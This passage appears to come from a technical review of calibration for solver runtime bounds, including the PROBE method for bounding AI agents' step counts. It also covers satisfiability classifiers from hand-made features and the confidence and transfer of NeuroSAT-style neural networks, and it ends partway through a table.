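If instances arrive one at a time and each true runtime becomes known, a program can correct its bounds as it goes. Gibbs and Candès proposed such a method in 2021, which Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026) describe in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*. The program keeps a working miss rate τ, which it uses in place of the target α to set each bound. After each result it updates

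τ_new = τ + η(α − e)

where e is 1 if the runtime exceeded the bound and 0 if not, and η is a step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.01, a miss lowers τ by 0.009, which raises the next bound, and a success raises τ by 0.001. The two balance when one run in ten is a miss.

This method doesn't assume exchangeability. Summing the updates shows that after T runs, the number of misses minus αT equals the net fall in τ divided by η. If the program outputs an infinite bound whenever τ is zero or below, it can't miss again until τ rises above zero. Starting from τ = 0.1, misses can therefore exceed a tenth of the runs by at most about 11 under any distribution shift.

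Those extra misses may all come at the start of a new family, when the bounds matter most. In this example, the first 12 runs could all exceed their bounds. The guarantee also covers only the average over the whole sequence, so a program could meet it by setting infinite bounds on nine runs out of ten and a bound of zero on the tenth.

### Agent runs that stop too early to check

The update depends on whether each bound held, which is often unknown in the setting Maor Lotan and colleagues study. They consider AI agents, language models that work on a task in many steps, for example by repeatedly editing and testing a program. Before each task, their method, PROBE, gives an upper bound on the number of steps until success. If the bound is 80 steps and the run is stopped at 50 to save money, nobody learns whether the bound would have held. Counting every such run as a miss makes later bounds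 too high, and ignoring the possible misses makes them too low.

A standard remedy is to choose at random which tasks to check. With probability π, the agent may run to its bound, and otherwise the task is skipped. Each observed miss counts as 1/π misses. If π is 0.2, 20 misses among 200 checked tasks give an estimate of 100 misses among all 1,000. The estimate is correct on average but noisy, since each task contributes either 0 or 5.

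PROBE adds a model's estimate ρ of the chance of a miss, a different quantity from the distance above. With π = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1, a skipped task counts as 0.1, a checked success as −0.4 and a checked miss as 4.6. If the true miss rate is 10%, the average is

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × (0.9 × (−0.4) + 0.1 × 4.6) = 0.1

The average stays correct even if ρ is wrong, because the adjustments for checked and skipped tasks cancel out. PROBE also chooses π for each task using a model of how the choice will affect later coverage, and keeps expected spending within a budget.

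The table gives results for records of agents working on real software problems, with an average budget of 15 steps per task. Coverage and bounds are averages over ten sequences of 1,000 tasks.

| Method | Coverage, 80% target | Mean bound (steps) | Coverage, 90% target | Mean bound (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own bound | 70% | 63 | 82% | 80 |
| Online update with weighted misses | 72% | 65 | 84% | 85 |
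| Same, with a penalty for skipped tasks | 91% | 192 | 97% | 258 |
| PROBE | 80% | 80 | 89% | 113 |

PROBE came closest to both targets. The paper mainly compares it with the penalized version, whose bounds are high partly because it adds a full miss for every skipped task. The penalized version's mean bound of 258 is close to 300, the longest run that Maor Lotan and colleagues kept in the data. Without the penalty, the same method gave bounds that were too low.

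The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. At 95% confidence, its allowance for chance alone is about 25 percentage points after 1,000 tasks if the method checks each task with a probability of at least 0.1. The evidence for PROBE's near-target coverage is therefore mainly experimental.

The experiments also differ from the intended use. For the software tasks, "time to success" is the number of entries in the agent's log, whether or not the agent solved the problem. In a second experiment, on document retrieval, it is the number of relevant documents for a query. The software tasks were in random order, so their difficulty did not drift. To test a shift, Maor Lotan and colleagues used artificial data in which the average number of steps rises slowly from 95 to 115 over 10,000 tasks. A new family of tasks could change the average suddenly and by much more.

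### Families as the unit of calibration

All these repairs start from individual runs. Lee and colleagues instead treat whole groups as the exchangeable units, which suits a collection of instance families. They assume that reordering the families, including the new one, or the instances within each family would not change the joint probability. Runs from the same family can then be arbitrarily similar.

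The method fits a model on some families and calibrates on K others. Each calibration family gets a weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among its runs, and the remaining 1/(K + 1) is placed at infinity to represent the new family. The margin is again the point below which a share 1 − α of the weight lies. For a run from a new family, coverage is at least 1 − α.

With one run from each of nine families, this is ordinary split conformal prediction with nine scores. The new family's score is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks, so it is at or below the largest of the nine scores with 90% probability, and no finite bound can guarantee more.

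More runs per family don't raise this limit. With 100 runs from each of the nine families, a tenth of the weight is still at infinity, so a 90% bound must use the largest of all 900 scores. Pooling the runs without regard to family would give a much lower bound, the 811th smallest score, but no guarantee for a tenth family. A 95% guarantee requires 19 calibration families, and a 99% guarantee requires 99. If Tanaka and colleagues split their 24 benchmark functions evenly between fitting and calibration, the highest guarantee with a finite bound would be 12/13, or 92%.

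The guarantee holds on average over families, so the bound may cover every run in nine new families and none in the tenth. It also requires the new family to be a typical draw from the same population as the old ones. Solver competition organizers choose families for variety and difficulty, so a company's scheduling problems may not belong to the same population.

A few solved instances from the new family can help. Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, use half of them to adjust the model's predictions for that family and the other half for calibration. Because only a few of the new family's scores are known, the method gives it the size of a randomly chosen old family, removes that old family from the calibration set, and counts the new family's missing scores as infinite.

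Suppose there are nine old families with ten instances each, and four solved instances from a new family. Removing one old family leaves eight, so each family, including the new one, has a weight of 1/9. Two of the four solved instances are used to adjust the predictions. That leaves eight of the new family's ten assumed scores, six of them unknown, so the weight at infinity is 6/8 of 1/9, or 8.3%. The highest level with a finite bound rises only from 90% to 91.7%. Any larger benefit must come from the adjusted predictions, which can make the scores smaller.

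The method assumes that a family's size is unrelated to how its instances behave. This is doubtful for SAT, because a random generator can easily produce thousands of formulas, while an industrial source may supply a dozen hard ones. Mallick and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and US census income data, not on runtimes.

Ordinary split conformal prediction gives a finite 90% bound from nine finished runs drawn at random from the new family, without any assumption about other families. The bound uses the largest of the nine scores, so it may be very high.

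## Satisfiability probabilities from hand-made features

The features used to predict runtime can also help estimate the probability that a formula is satisfiable. Classifiers that use these features do much better than guessing, even on random formulas chosen to be hard. The main studies tested them only on the kinds of formula they were trained on.

### From features to a probability

Logistic regression multiplies each feature x_l by a weight w_l, adds the products to a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

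P(satisfiable | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b + Σ w_l · x_l)))

The total is the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose b is 0 and a formula has two features, with values of 1 and 0.5 and weights of 1.2 and −0.7. The total is 0.85, which gives a probability of 0.70, or odds of about 7 to 3.

Training chooses the weights that minimize the log score on formulas with known answers. If the method doesn't penalize large values of b, the average output on the training formulas equals the share of them that are satisfiable, so the classifier's probabilities depend on that base rate.

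### The random 3-SAT threshold

Random 3-SAT formulas switch from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable as the number of clauses per variable rises. Each clause rules out an eighth of all variable assignments, so a formula with n variables and m clauses has 2^n · (7/8)^m solutions on average. This average falls below 1 at 5.19 clauses per variable. The switch comes earlier, near 4.26, because a few formulas with huge numbers of solutions keep the average high.

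About half of random 3-SAT formulas are satisfiable when the ratio of clauses to variables is near 4.26. If all the formulas have this same ratio, a classifier that uses only the ratio can do no better than chance. Solvers also tend to take longest near this ratio, so these formulas are a standard hard test.

Until 2026, nobody had proved that the threshold for 3-SAT settles at a fixed ratio as formulas grow. Ehud Friedgut had shown in 1999 that the switch becomes sharp, but its location could still have drifted with the number of variables. *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (Gamarnik, 2026) describes how Carenini and then OpenAI ruled out such drift for every clause length. *Threshold existence for random NAE-k-SAT and random hypergraph 2-colourability* (Zakharov, 2026) points out that Carenini's proof does not identify the value. A method from physics predicts 4.267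 for 3-SAT. *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (Vorobyev, 2026) proves that the value can't be above 4.268, while the lower bound is still 3.52.

An earlier example showed that adding one clause can make a formula unsatisfiable while barely changing its features. The chance of this depends on how many variables are frozen, Gamarnik's term for variables that have the same value in every solution. A new clause makes a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable only if all three of its variables are frozen at values that violate it. If f of the n variables are frozen, a random clause does this with probability (f/2n)³, which is 1 in 64 when half are frozen.

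### One classifier for each of four distributions

In *Hierarchical Hardness Models for SAT*, Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2007) used 84 features to train a separate sparse logistic classifier (one with many weights set to zero) on each of four distributions. They tested each classifier on new formulas from its own distribution.

| Formulas | Share satisfiable | Accuracy, all features | Accuracy, best five features |
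|---|---|---|---|
| Random 3-SAT, 3.26 to 5.26 clauses per variable | 50.0% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Random 3-SAT, 4.26 clauses per variable | 50.7% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Quasigroup completion (filling in a partial Latin square) | 58.7% | 96.0% | 93.0% |
| Coloring small-world graphs | 55.9% | 73.4% | 73.2% |

A rule that checks only whether the ratio is below 4.26 is already right 96.3% of the time, which makes the first row less impressive. In the second row the ratio is constant, so the gain over guessing comes entirely from other features.

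The classifiers were more accurate when their outputs were closer to 0 or 1, which shows discrimination. Xu and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the output, which comes close to a calibration test, but they didn't compare the accuracy with the output values or report a calibration error.

### Two runtime models and a weight

The classifier was meant to improve runtime forecasts. A solver can stop at the first solution it finds, but it has to rule out every setting of the variables to prove that there is none. Runtime therefore depends on the features differently in the two cases, so Xu and colleagues trained one runtime model on satisfiable formulas and another on unsatisfiable ones.

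Using the wrong model makes runtime predictions much less accurate. For the solver SatELite on quasigroup problems, the satisfiable-case model had an error of 1.49 in log10 runtime when applied to all formulas, and the unsatisfiable-case model had an error of 0.68. A single model trained on both kinds of formula had an error of 0.43. Picking the more accurate specialized model for each formula would have given an error of 0.25, but this requires already knowing the runtime.

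The combined model weights the two forecasts:

P(y | x, s) = Σ_z P(z | x, s) · N(y; μ_z, β_z)

Here y is the log runtime, s the classifier's output, z the model that will be more accurate on this formula, and N a normal density with that model's mean and standard deviation. A second logistic function computes the weights from s and the features. The better model is usually the one trained on formulas with the same answer as this one, so the weights are close to the probabilities of the two answers.

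The mixture lowered SatELite's error from 0.43 to 0.37. Across solvers, the gains were large where the classifier was accurate, small on random formulas at the threshold, and close to zero on graph coloring. *Restart Strategy Selection using Machine Learning Techniques* (2009) also used a logistic estimate of satisfiability to choose a runtime model, and judged that at least 80% accuracy was achievable on most benchmark families.

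Xu and colleagues found that the runtime forecasts were more accurate when the classifier was more confident. A simple case shows why. Suppose the two models predict 10 and 1,000 seconds, and each is exactly right for its own kind of formula. If the weight on the satisfiable case is p and the true share of satisfiable formulas is q, the mean squared error in log10 runtime is

4 · (q(1 − q) + (p − q)²)

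The typical error is a factor of 10 when p and q are both 0.5, and a factor of 2.7 when both are 0.95. But if p is 0.95 and q is 0.5, as might happen in a new family, the typical error is a factor of 22. High confidence therefore indicates a good runtime forecast only while the classifier stays roughly calibrated.

The published plot of this relationship covers one solver, SatELite, on the quasigroup problems. Many of those formulas had an output of 0 or 1 and almost no runtime error, so very easy formulas may explain part of the pattern. The mixture defines a full runtime distribution, but the study fitted and scored only its mean, so the coverage of its intervals is unknown.

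### From 100 to 600 variables

All the random formulas in the 2007 study had 400 variables, so the result at the threshold might have depended on their small size. Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (*Predicting Satisfiability at the Phase Transition*, 2012) therefore generated 1,000 threshold formulas at each of 21 sizes. The median solving time rose from too short to measure at 100 variables to ten hours at 600. For n variables, they placed the threshold at 4.258n + 58.26 · n^(−2/3) clauses, an empirical formula that gives 4.285 clauses per variable at 100 variables and 4.259 at 600. They counted the 117 formulas that remained unsolved at 600 variables as unsatisfiable.

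The classifier was a forest of 99 decision trees that each voted "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable". Its accuracy was between 68% and 76% at every size. *Predicting Propositional Satisfiability via End-to-End Learning* (Cameron, Chen and colleagues, 2020) later reported about 79% accuracy on average for neural networks that read the formula directly, compared with 73% for this kind of forest.

The forest's confidence was the share of trees that voted "satisfiable". This share is not necessarily a calibrated probability. For example, if each of the 99 trees places a formula in a group of training formulas that are 60% satisfiable, they all vote "satisfiable" and the share is 1. In practice, the forest was almost always right when the share was near 0 or 1, and its accuracy fell toward 50% when the share was near 0.5. Calibration requires this pattern near 0, 0.5 and 1, but the paper gives no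 calibration figures for the rest of the range.

Xu and colleagues gave two arguments that accuracy does not fall with size. First, they compared all 210 pairs of sizes and found that accuracy was significantly higher on the larger formulas in 133 pairs and significantly lower in only 21. Second, they trained a forest on 25,000 extra formulas with 100 variables, and it did about as well at every size as the forests trained for that size.

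### Two features and three leaves

Two features were enough for most of this accuracy. The first comes from converting the formula into a linear program, an easier problem in which variables can take fractional values between 0 and 1. It measures how much the distance from each variable's value to the nearest whole number varies across variables. The second is the average imbalance between how often each variable appears plain and how often it appears negated.

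Xu and colleagues trained a single tree with these two features on the 100-variable formulas. If the first feature is above average, the tree predicts "satisfiable". Otherwise it predicts "satisfiable" for unbalanced formulas and "unsatisfiable" for balanced ones. Its accuracy was above 65% at every size tested, and they conjecture that it stays above 50% however large the formulas become.

Across all 21 sizes, the share of satisfiable formulas was 60 to 70% in the first leaf, about 50% in the second and 20 to 30% in the third. If each leaf had output the share measured at 100 variables, its probabilities would have been calibrated to within about ten percentage points at every size. The change in size is a mild shift, because the generator and the base rate stayed the same.

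Both the tree and the forest also needed data from the new size, because Xu and colleagues rescaled every feature before each test to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, using formulas of the same size as the test formulas. Rescaling matters for the imbalance feature because it is an average over variables, so its spread is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of their number. The tree's cutoff is 0.165 standard deviations above the mean at 100 variables, but without rescaling it would be about 0.40 above at 600. If the feature is normally distributed, the share of formulas above the cutoff would drop from 43% to 34%, even though the share that are satisfiable hasn't changed.

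Rescaling requires no solved formulas, and a random generator can supply as many unsolved ones as needed. An industrial source with only a dozen formulas would give much rougher estimates of the mean and spread.

### Why 86% became about 70%

The two studies differ mainly in their features. The 2007 features included results from short runs of search programs, which sometimes solve a small formula and so give the classifier the answer. All five of the best features for threshold formulas came from such runs. The 2012 study left out these features and used 61 that can't solve a formula. The change of classifier made almost no difference, since the forest came within 0.2 percentage points of the old accuracy when Xu and colleagues tested it on the 2007 threshold formulas.

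At 400 variables, the 2012 forest was right 72.4% of the time. Overall accuracy would be 86.5% if the search runs had settled about half of the formulas and the classifier had been right on 72.4% of the rest. The true share settled is probably lower, because the progress of an unfinished search is also informative.

Features from search runs could also make a classifier miscalibrated on larger formulas. Suppose half the formulas of each size are satisfiable, and a short search solves 80% of the satisfiable ones at the smaller size. When the search fails, the chance that the formula is satisfiable is 0.1/0.6, or 17%. If the search solves only 10% of the satisfiable formulas at a larger size, the chance after a failure is 0.45/0.95, or 47%, but a classifier trained on the smaller formulas would still output 17%.

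### Competition formulas

Shavit and Hoos (2024), in *Revisiting SATZilla Features in 2024*, updated the program that computes the features and tested it on formulas from the 2022 and 2023 SAT Competitions. The old program failed to compute even the most basic features for more than a fifth of the 2023 formulas, while the new one succeeded on all of them. The new features made satisfiability predictions up to 3% more accurate.

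This study used cross-validation within each competition. Like the 2007 and 2012 studies, it did not test a classifier on a family missing from the training data. It left out formulas with unknown answers, which are likely to be among the hardest. For satisfiability, it reported only accuracy.

### Correcting for a new base rate

Multiplying a classifier's odds by those of the new family, as in the earlier example of a base-rate shift, works only for a classifier with a training base rate of 50%. In general, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a formula with features x is satisfiable as

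P(sat | x) / P(unsat | x) = [P(x | sat) / P(x | unsat)] · [r / (1 − r)]

where r is the base rate. The first factor compares how common these features are among satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. If that stays the same and the base rate changes from r to r′, only the second factor changes:

new odds = old odds · [r′ / (1 − r′)] / [r / (1 − r)]

Suppose a calibrated classifier trained at 50% satisfiable outputs 0.7, or odds of 7 to 3. In a family that is 90% satisfiable, the prior odds rise from 1 to 9, which multiplies the classifier's odds by 9 to give 21 to 1. The corrected probability is therefore 21/22, or about 0.95. In logistic regression, this is the same as adding ln 9, or about 2.2, to the constant b.

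| Original output (trained at 50%) | Corrected for 90% satisfiable | Corrected for 10% satisfiable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The correction preserves the formulas' ranking, so the AUROC within the family stays the same. It can change the predicted answer. For example, an output of 0.3 becomes 0.79 in the family that is 90% satisfiable.

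The new base rate is often unknown, and solved formulas can give a biased estimate of it. If half of a family is satisfiable, and a solver finishes 80% of the satisfiable formulas but 40% of the unsatisfiable ones, two thirds of the solved formulas are satisfiable. A correction based on that share would raise an output of 0.5 to 0.67, when it should stay at 0.5.

### Why the correction rarely fits a new family

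The correction assumes that only the base rate has changed, but features differ enough between families that they can show which one a formula came from. *The Fractal Dimension of SAT Formulas* (2013) found that three or four features identified a formula's family about as well as a standard set of 138.

The assumption can fail even within random 3-SAT. The usual way to generate a set that is 90% satisfiable is to use fewer clauses per variable, which also changes the features of the satisfiable formulas. Changing only the base rate would require taking formulas at the threshold, solving them, and randomly discarding eight of every nine unsatisfiable ones.

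When the assumption fails, the correction may not help even if it uses the correct base rate. Suppose that 90% of a family of circuit formulas are satisfiable, and that the features useful on random formulas carry no information about them. The right probability is then 0.9 for every formula, but the correction changes an output of 0.1 to 0.5 and an output of 0.9 to 0.99. Predicting the base rate for every formula would give better calibration.

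## Confidence signals of neural satisfiability classifiers

Neural networks can predict satisfiability directly from a formula, without hand-made features. *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (Selsam, Lamm and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known of these networks, NeuroSAT, which was trained only to classify formulas as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. NeuroSAT learned to search for satisfying assignments, and its confidence seems to depend mostly on whether it has found one.

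### One vote per literal

NeuroSAT represents a formula as a graph with one node for each clause and one for each literal, which is a variable or its negation. Edges connect each clause to the literals it contains, and a different kind of edge connects each variable to its negation. Every node has a state, a list of 128 numbers. All literal nodes start with one state, and all clause nodes start with another.

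The network then updates the states in rounds, a process called message passing. In each round, every clause adds up messages computed from the states of its literals and updates its own state. Every literal then adds up the messages from its clauses and combines them with the state of its negation. In a formula with the clauses "x or y" and "not x or y", the literal y receives two messages and x receives only one, so their states begin to differ. Later rounds carry information farther across the graph.

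After the last round, a small network turns each literal's state into a single number, its vote. The average vote is the predicted log-odds that the formula is satisfiable, which a sigmoid converts to a probability, as in logistic regression.

Suppose all 80 literals vote −0.5, which gives a probability of 0.38. If four of them switch to 3, the average vote rises to −0.325 and the probability rises only to 0.42. If all 80 vote 4, the probability is 0.98.

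Reordering the variables or clauses doesn't change the network's output, and neither does swapping a variable with its negation throughout the formula. The same weights work for any number of variables and rounds, so it can run on formulas much larger than those it trained on.

### Training pairs that differ in one literal

Selsam and colleagues wanted training formulas whose answers a network couldn't guess from simple statistics. Their generator, SR, adds random clauses until a solver finds the formula unsatisfiable. It then negates one literal in the last clause. This makes the formula satisfiable, because every solution of the earlier clauses made that literal false. The two versions have opposite answers but differ in only one literal out of about a thousand, and exactly half of the training formulas are satisfiable.

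The network was trained on millions of formulas with 10 to 40 variables, running for 26 rounds on each. It classified 85% of new 40-variable formulas correctly, including 96% of the unsatisfiable ones but only 73% of the satisfiable ones. A standard recurrent network, which reads the clauses in order, did not exceed 50% accuracy even on its own training formulas.

### Low confidence until a solution appears

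Selsam and colleagues plotted the votes on a satisfiable formula with 20 variables. For several rounds, nearly every literal voted weakly for "unsatisfiable". A few scattered literals then switched, with little effect on the average vote. Then all the literals suddenly voted strongly for "satisfiable", and the votes stopped changing. The pattern was similar on every satisfiable formula that the network classified correctly. On the formulas it called unsatisfiable, the network kept voting weakly for that answer and never became highly confident, however long it ran.

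When the network's answer switches from "unsatisfiable" to "satisfiable", the literals' states separate into two groups. Setting one group true and the other false, or the reverse, gives two candidate assignments. One of the two was a solution for 70% of the satisfiable test formulas. "Unsatisfiable" therefore roughly means that the network has not yet found a solution.

Running NeuroSAT for more rounds doesn't always help. In *G4SATBench*, Li, Guo and Si (2023) extracted its candidate assignment after every round and compared the sequence with greedy local search, which keeps changing variables to reduce the number of violated clauses. The network behaved similarly, except that it changed many variables at once. It could settle on an assignment that violated some clauses and then barely change it. Once that happens, further rounds without a solution add little evidence that none exists.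 *Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms* (2024) also finds similarities between trained networks and two approximation methods, belief propagation and semidefinite programming.

### Only "satisfiable" is cheap to check

Checking a candidate assignment against 200 clauses takes almost no time. The table shows the published percentages applied to 1,000 formulas, half of them satisfiable, with 40 variables each, assuming that the network answered "satisfiable" whenever it had found a solution.

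| Result | Actually satisfiable | Actually unsatisfiable | Answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Satisfiable", and a candidate assignment works | 350 | 0 | 100% |
| "Satisfiable", but neither candidate works | 15 | 20 | 43% |
| "Unsatisfiable" | 135 | 480 | 78% |

Without the check, 95% of the "satisfiable" answers are right. The check separates them into a large group that is certain to be right and a small group that is right about half the time, even though the network may have voted strongly in both. A calibrated network would average 95% confidence in its "satisfiable" answers and 78% in its "unsatisfiable" ones. NeuroSAT's votes for "unsatisfiable" are also weaker, so the difference is at least in the right direction.

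Solvers back an "unsatisfiable" answer with a proof, but NeuroSAT gives none. The only general way to check its prediction is to run a solver, which is the computation the prediction was meant to avoid. *Graph Neural Reasoning May Fail in Certifying Boolean Unsatisfiability* (2019) argues that such networks are limited in reasoning about unsatisfiability, but calls it an open question whether they are provably unable to do it.

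Changing the training data can reverse which answer gets the strong votes. Selsam and colleagues trained the same kind of network on formulas in which every unsatisfiable example contained one of three small contradictions, each three to nine clauses long. This version, NeuroUNSAT, classified all its test formulas correctly and voted strongly for "unsatisfiable" when it found one of the contradictions. The literals involved formed a separate group 98% of the time, so a solver could try to prove the contradiction from a few clauses. But Selsam and colleagues think the network had only memorized the three patterns. On a new family of formulas with other contradictions, such a network may wrongly predict "satisfiable" with high confidence because the familiar ones are absent.

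### Larger formulas

NeuroSAT can solve formulas larger than those in its training data, but less often and only with more rounds. The table shows its results on formulas from the same generator. The last column is calculated for a set in which half the formulas are satisfiable.

| Variables | Rounds | Satisfiable formulas solved | Unsolved formulas that are unsatisfiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 26 | 70% | 77% |
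| 200 | 26 | under 10% | under 53% |
| 200 | about 104 | 25% | 57% |

The network would have to lower its confidence in "unsatisfiable" from about 77% to almost 50% to stay calibrated on formulas with 200 variables and the same number of rounds. Selsam and colleagues don't report whether its votes weakened. The classifiers that used features from short search runs had the same problem, since a failed search is weaker evidence of unsatisfiability on a larger formula.

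Cameron and colleagues tested transfer to much harder formulas, at the random 3-SAT threshold. They compared NeuroSAT's architecture with an exchangeable network, which treats the formula as a matrix with a row for each clause and a column for each variable. Each of the network's eight layers combines an entry with averages over its row, its column and the whole matrix. Each layer has its own weights, whereas NeuroSAT reuses its weights in every round. The table shows accuracy after training only on the easy formulas with 100 variables.

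| Test formulas | Forest with hand-made features | Exchangeable network | NeuroSAT architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 variables | 69.5% | 75.8% | 73.4% |
| 300 variables | 71.1% | 78.0% | 72.9% |
| 450 variables | 69.2% | 77.8% | 69.9% |
| 600 variables | 73.9% | 80.9% | 68.3% |
| 600 variables, after training on 600 | 81.3% | 83.7% | 81.6% |

Compared with training at full size, the exchangeable network lost about three points and the NeuroSAT architecture lost 13. Each test set had 1,000 formulas, so differences of one or two points could be due to chance. The NeuroSAT architecture ran for 32 rounds at every size, and more rounds might have helped it on the larger formulas.

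Formula size reduced accuracy more in tests on the SR formulas. Fu, Tompkins and colleagues (2025), in *Structure based SAT dataset for analysing GNN generalisation*, trained NeuroSAT on formulas with 10 to 40 variables. Its accuracy was about 95% on new formulas of that size, but 65 to 74% with 40 to 100 variables and 54 to 59% with 100 to 200, depending on which subset of the data it was trained on. Larger formulas are also inherently harder, but that explains only part of the drop, because Li and colleagues got 78% when they trained and tested on formulas with 40 to 200 variables.

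### New structure at the same size

StructureSAT, a collection assembled by Fu and colleagues, also tests changes in structure at a fixed size. A network trained on random 3-SAT with about 4.7 clauses per variable was right on 95.5% of new formulas with that ratio. Its accuracy was higher at every other ratio tested, reaching 97.6% at 3.5 and 99.4% at 6. A shift in features can therefore make prediction easier. The test sets pair satisfiable with unsatisfiable formulas, so the base rate is 50% at every ratio, and the results don't show how the network would do with the natural base rates.

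A less visible property, the backbone, did much more harm. The backbone of a satisfiable formula is the set of variables that have the same value in every solution. Fu and colleagues tested NeuroSAT on satisfiable formulas that all had 100 variables and 403 clauses.

| Backbone size | Formulas correctly called satisfiable |
|---|---|
| 10 | 97.1% |
| 30 | 84.4% |
| 50 | 71.8% |
| 70 | 67.9% |
| 90 | 42.6% |

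A larger backbone leaves less freedom in choosing a solution, which may make it harder for the network to find one. The network would give the wrong answer for most formulas in a family like those in the last row. Neither formula size nor the clause ratio would reveal the problem, and computing the backbone requires solving the formula.

Small changes to familiar formulas can also cause errors when they are chosen to do so. *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) changed 5% of the literals and made NeuroSAT wrong on the vast majority of formulas from its training distribution. Training on such examples helped, but stronger changes still caused errors. These results show a worst case rather than the usual loss of accuracy, because a real change of formula family isn't designed to cause errors.

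### Transfer to other kinds of problem

Selsam and colleagues tested NeuroSAT on formulas that encode questions about small graphs, such as whether the nodes can be colored with three colors so that no two neighbors match. They generated 7,200 formulas and kept the 4,888 that were satisfiable. With 512 rounds, the network found solutions for 85% of these, even though it had trained only on random formulas. Survey propagation, an established message-passing method that involves no learning, solved none of them. The result shows that the search transfers, but because the test left out the 2,312 unsatisfiable formulas, it doesn't measure how often the network would have wrongly voted "satisfiable."

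Results are less favorable in tests with both kinds of formula. Li and colleagues built a benchmark of seven generators and found that networks trained on one usually did poorly on the others, although those trained on SR formulas transferred better. The table compares results for one architecture, the graph isomorphism network, from two studies. The first results column shows Li and colleagues' networks, trained and tested on the same family. The second shows Fu and colleagues' networks, trained on SR formulas, with a range over eight subsets of the training data.

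| Test family | Trained on the same family | Trained on SR formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Random 3-SAT | 95% | 88–94% |
| Artificial industrial, popularity model | 97% | 87–95% |
| Artificial industrial, community model | 98% | 64–76% |
| Vertex cover | 100% | 56–66% |
| Dominating set | 100% | 55–65% |
| Clique | 98% | 49–57% |

The networks transferred well to two families but scored close to chance on clique problems. They had no difficulty with these families when trained on them, so the losses come from the shift. Networks trained on graph-coloring formulas did worse, averaging about 50% accuracy on other families. Fu and colleagues also tested 12 real industrial formulas. Accuracies ranged from 57 to 86%, but with so few formulas, each one accounts for more than eight percentage points of accuracy.

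The number of rounds probably doesn't explain why Selsam and colleagues got better results on graph problems than Fu and colleagues, who used only 32. When Fu and colleagues raised the number to 200 on coloring formulas, accuracy improved by only about one point. The two groups also measured performance differently. A network that finds a solution for 85% of satisfiable formulas could still have low accuracy if it often answered "satisfiable" for unsatisfiable ones.

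Adding learned clauses, which solvers derive from a formula during their search, is another kind of shift, though it doesn't change the formula's solutions. Fu and colleagues trained a network on SR formulas with learned clauses added, about 16% as many as the original clauses. The network then classified 99.9% of random 3-SAT formulas correctly when they included learned clauses, but only 50.0% when they didn't. On a balanced test set, exactly 50.0% suggests that the network gave every formula the same answer.

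### Formulas that look identical to the network

This kind of network cannot avoid some errors. *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* gives a formula that requires x to equal z, x to differ from y, and y to differ from z. Setting x and z true and y false satisfies it. Changing the last condition to "y equals z" makes it unsatisfiable. Each condition takes two clauses of two literals, and in both formulas every literal appears in exactly two clauses. All the literals start in the same state, so they receive the same messages in every round and stay identical. The network therefore gives both formulas the same probability.

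The paper proves that the same happens with any two formulas of equal size in which every clause has three literals and every literal appears in three clauses. Deciding whether such formulas are satisfiable is still NP-complete, like SAT in general. Because NeuroSAT averages its votes, it would give all of these formulas the same probability, whatever their size, and so would not discriminate between satisfiable and unsatisfiable ones.

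Random starting states would let the literals differ. When Li and colleagues tried them on SR and random 3-SAT formulas, accuracy changed by at most about one point. However, ordinary random formulas rarely have this problem. The expressiveness paper finds that message passing quickly distinguishes the literals in random formulas, but in industrial and handmade competition formulas it often needs more rounds and sometimes can't distinguish them well enough to produce a solution. Good results on random formulas may therefore hide this weakness.

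### Training formulas built to match a target

If networks do best on the family they trained on, one remedy is to generate training formulas that resemble the target. *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction* does this without running a solver. For a satisfiable formula, the generator picks a random solution and writes clauses that the solution satisfies. It matches the target family in clause length, in how unevenly variables occur, and in how many literals per clause are true. For an unsatisfiable formula, it picks a few variables and includes every combination of them and their negations as a clause. With three variables, this gives eight clauses that no assignment can satisfy together. The generator then fills out the formula with clauses that match the target.

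Generating a pair of formulas with 250 variables takes 9 milliseconds this way, compared with about four seconds when a solver has to find the answers. A classifier trained on 10,000 formulas generated this way was right on 64.0% of the benchmark's easy 3-SAT formulas. The same network stayed near chance when trained on generated data that didn't match the target. Li and colleagues reached about 96% on easy 3-SAT, but they trained on 160,000 formulas from the benchmark's own generator.

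The artificial contradiction may be part of the reason. Every unsatisfiable training formula contains it, but a random 3-SAT formula almost never has eight clauses on the same three variables. A network that learned only to detect this pattern would classify every test formula as satisfiable and be right half the time. It could be perfectly calibrated on the generated formulas but very overconfident on the test set. The paper warns that models may overfit to regularities of the generator.

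Part of the 64.0% score comes from a design change that helps the network track violated clauses, since a version without it scored 60.5%. But the test set has only 200 formulas, so the difference is seven formulas.

For transfer to other sizes and to SR formulas, the paper measures the share of clauses that a predicted assignment satisfies. High scores are easy to reach, because a random assignment already satisfies 87.5% of three-literal clauses on average. An assignment that satisfies 99% of the clauses in a 500-clause formula still violates five, so it doesn't solve the formula. The measure doesn't use the predicted probability of satisfiability, so it can't be used to assess calibration.

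### What accuracy near 50% means for calibration

The tests on new families measure accuracy or solutions found. No study seems to have measured the calibration of these SAT networks on such families, whether with reliability curves, ensembles or fitted temperatures. The same accuracy is compatible with a wide range of calibration errors. If half the formulas in a new family are satisfiable and a network gives them all the same answer with the same confidence, its accuracy is 50% whether that confidence is 51%, which is nearly calibrated, or 99%, which is badly overconfident.

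| Confidence in every answer | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
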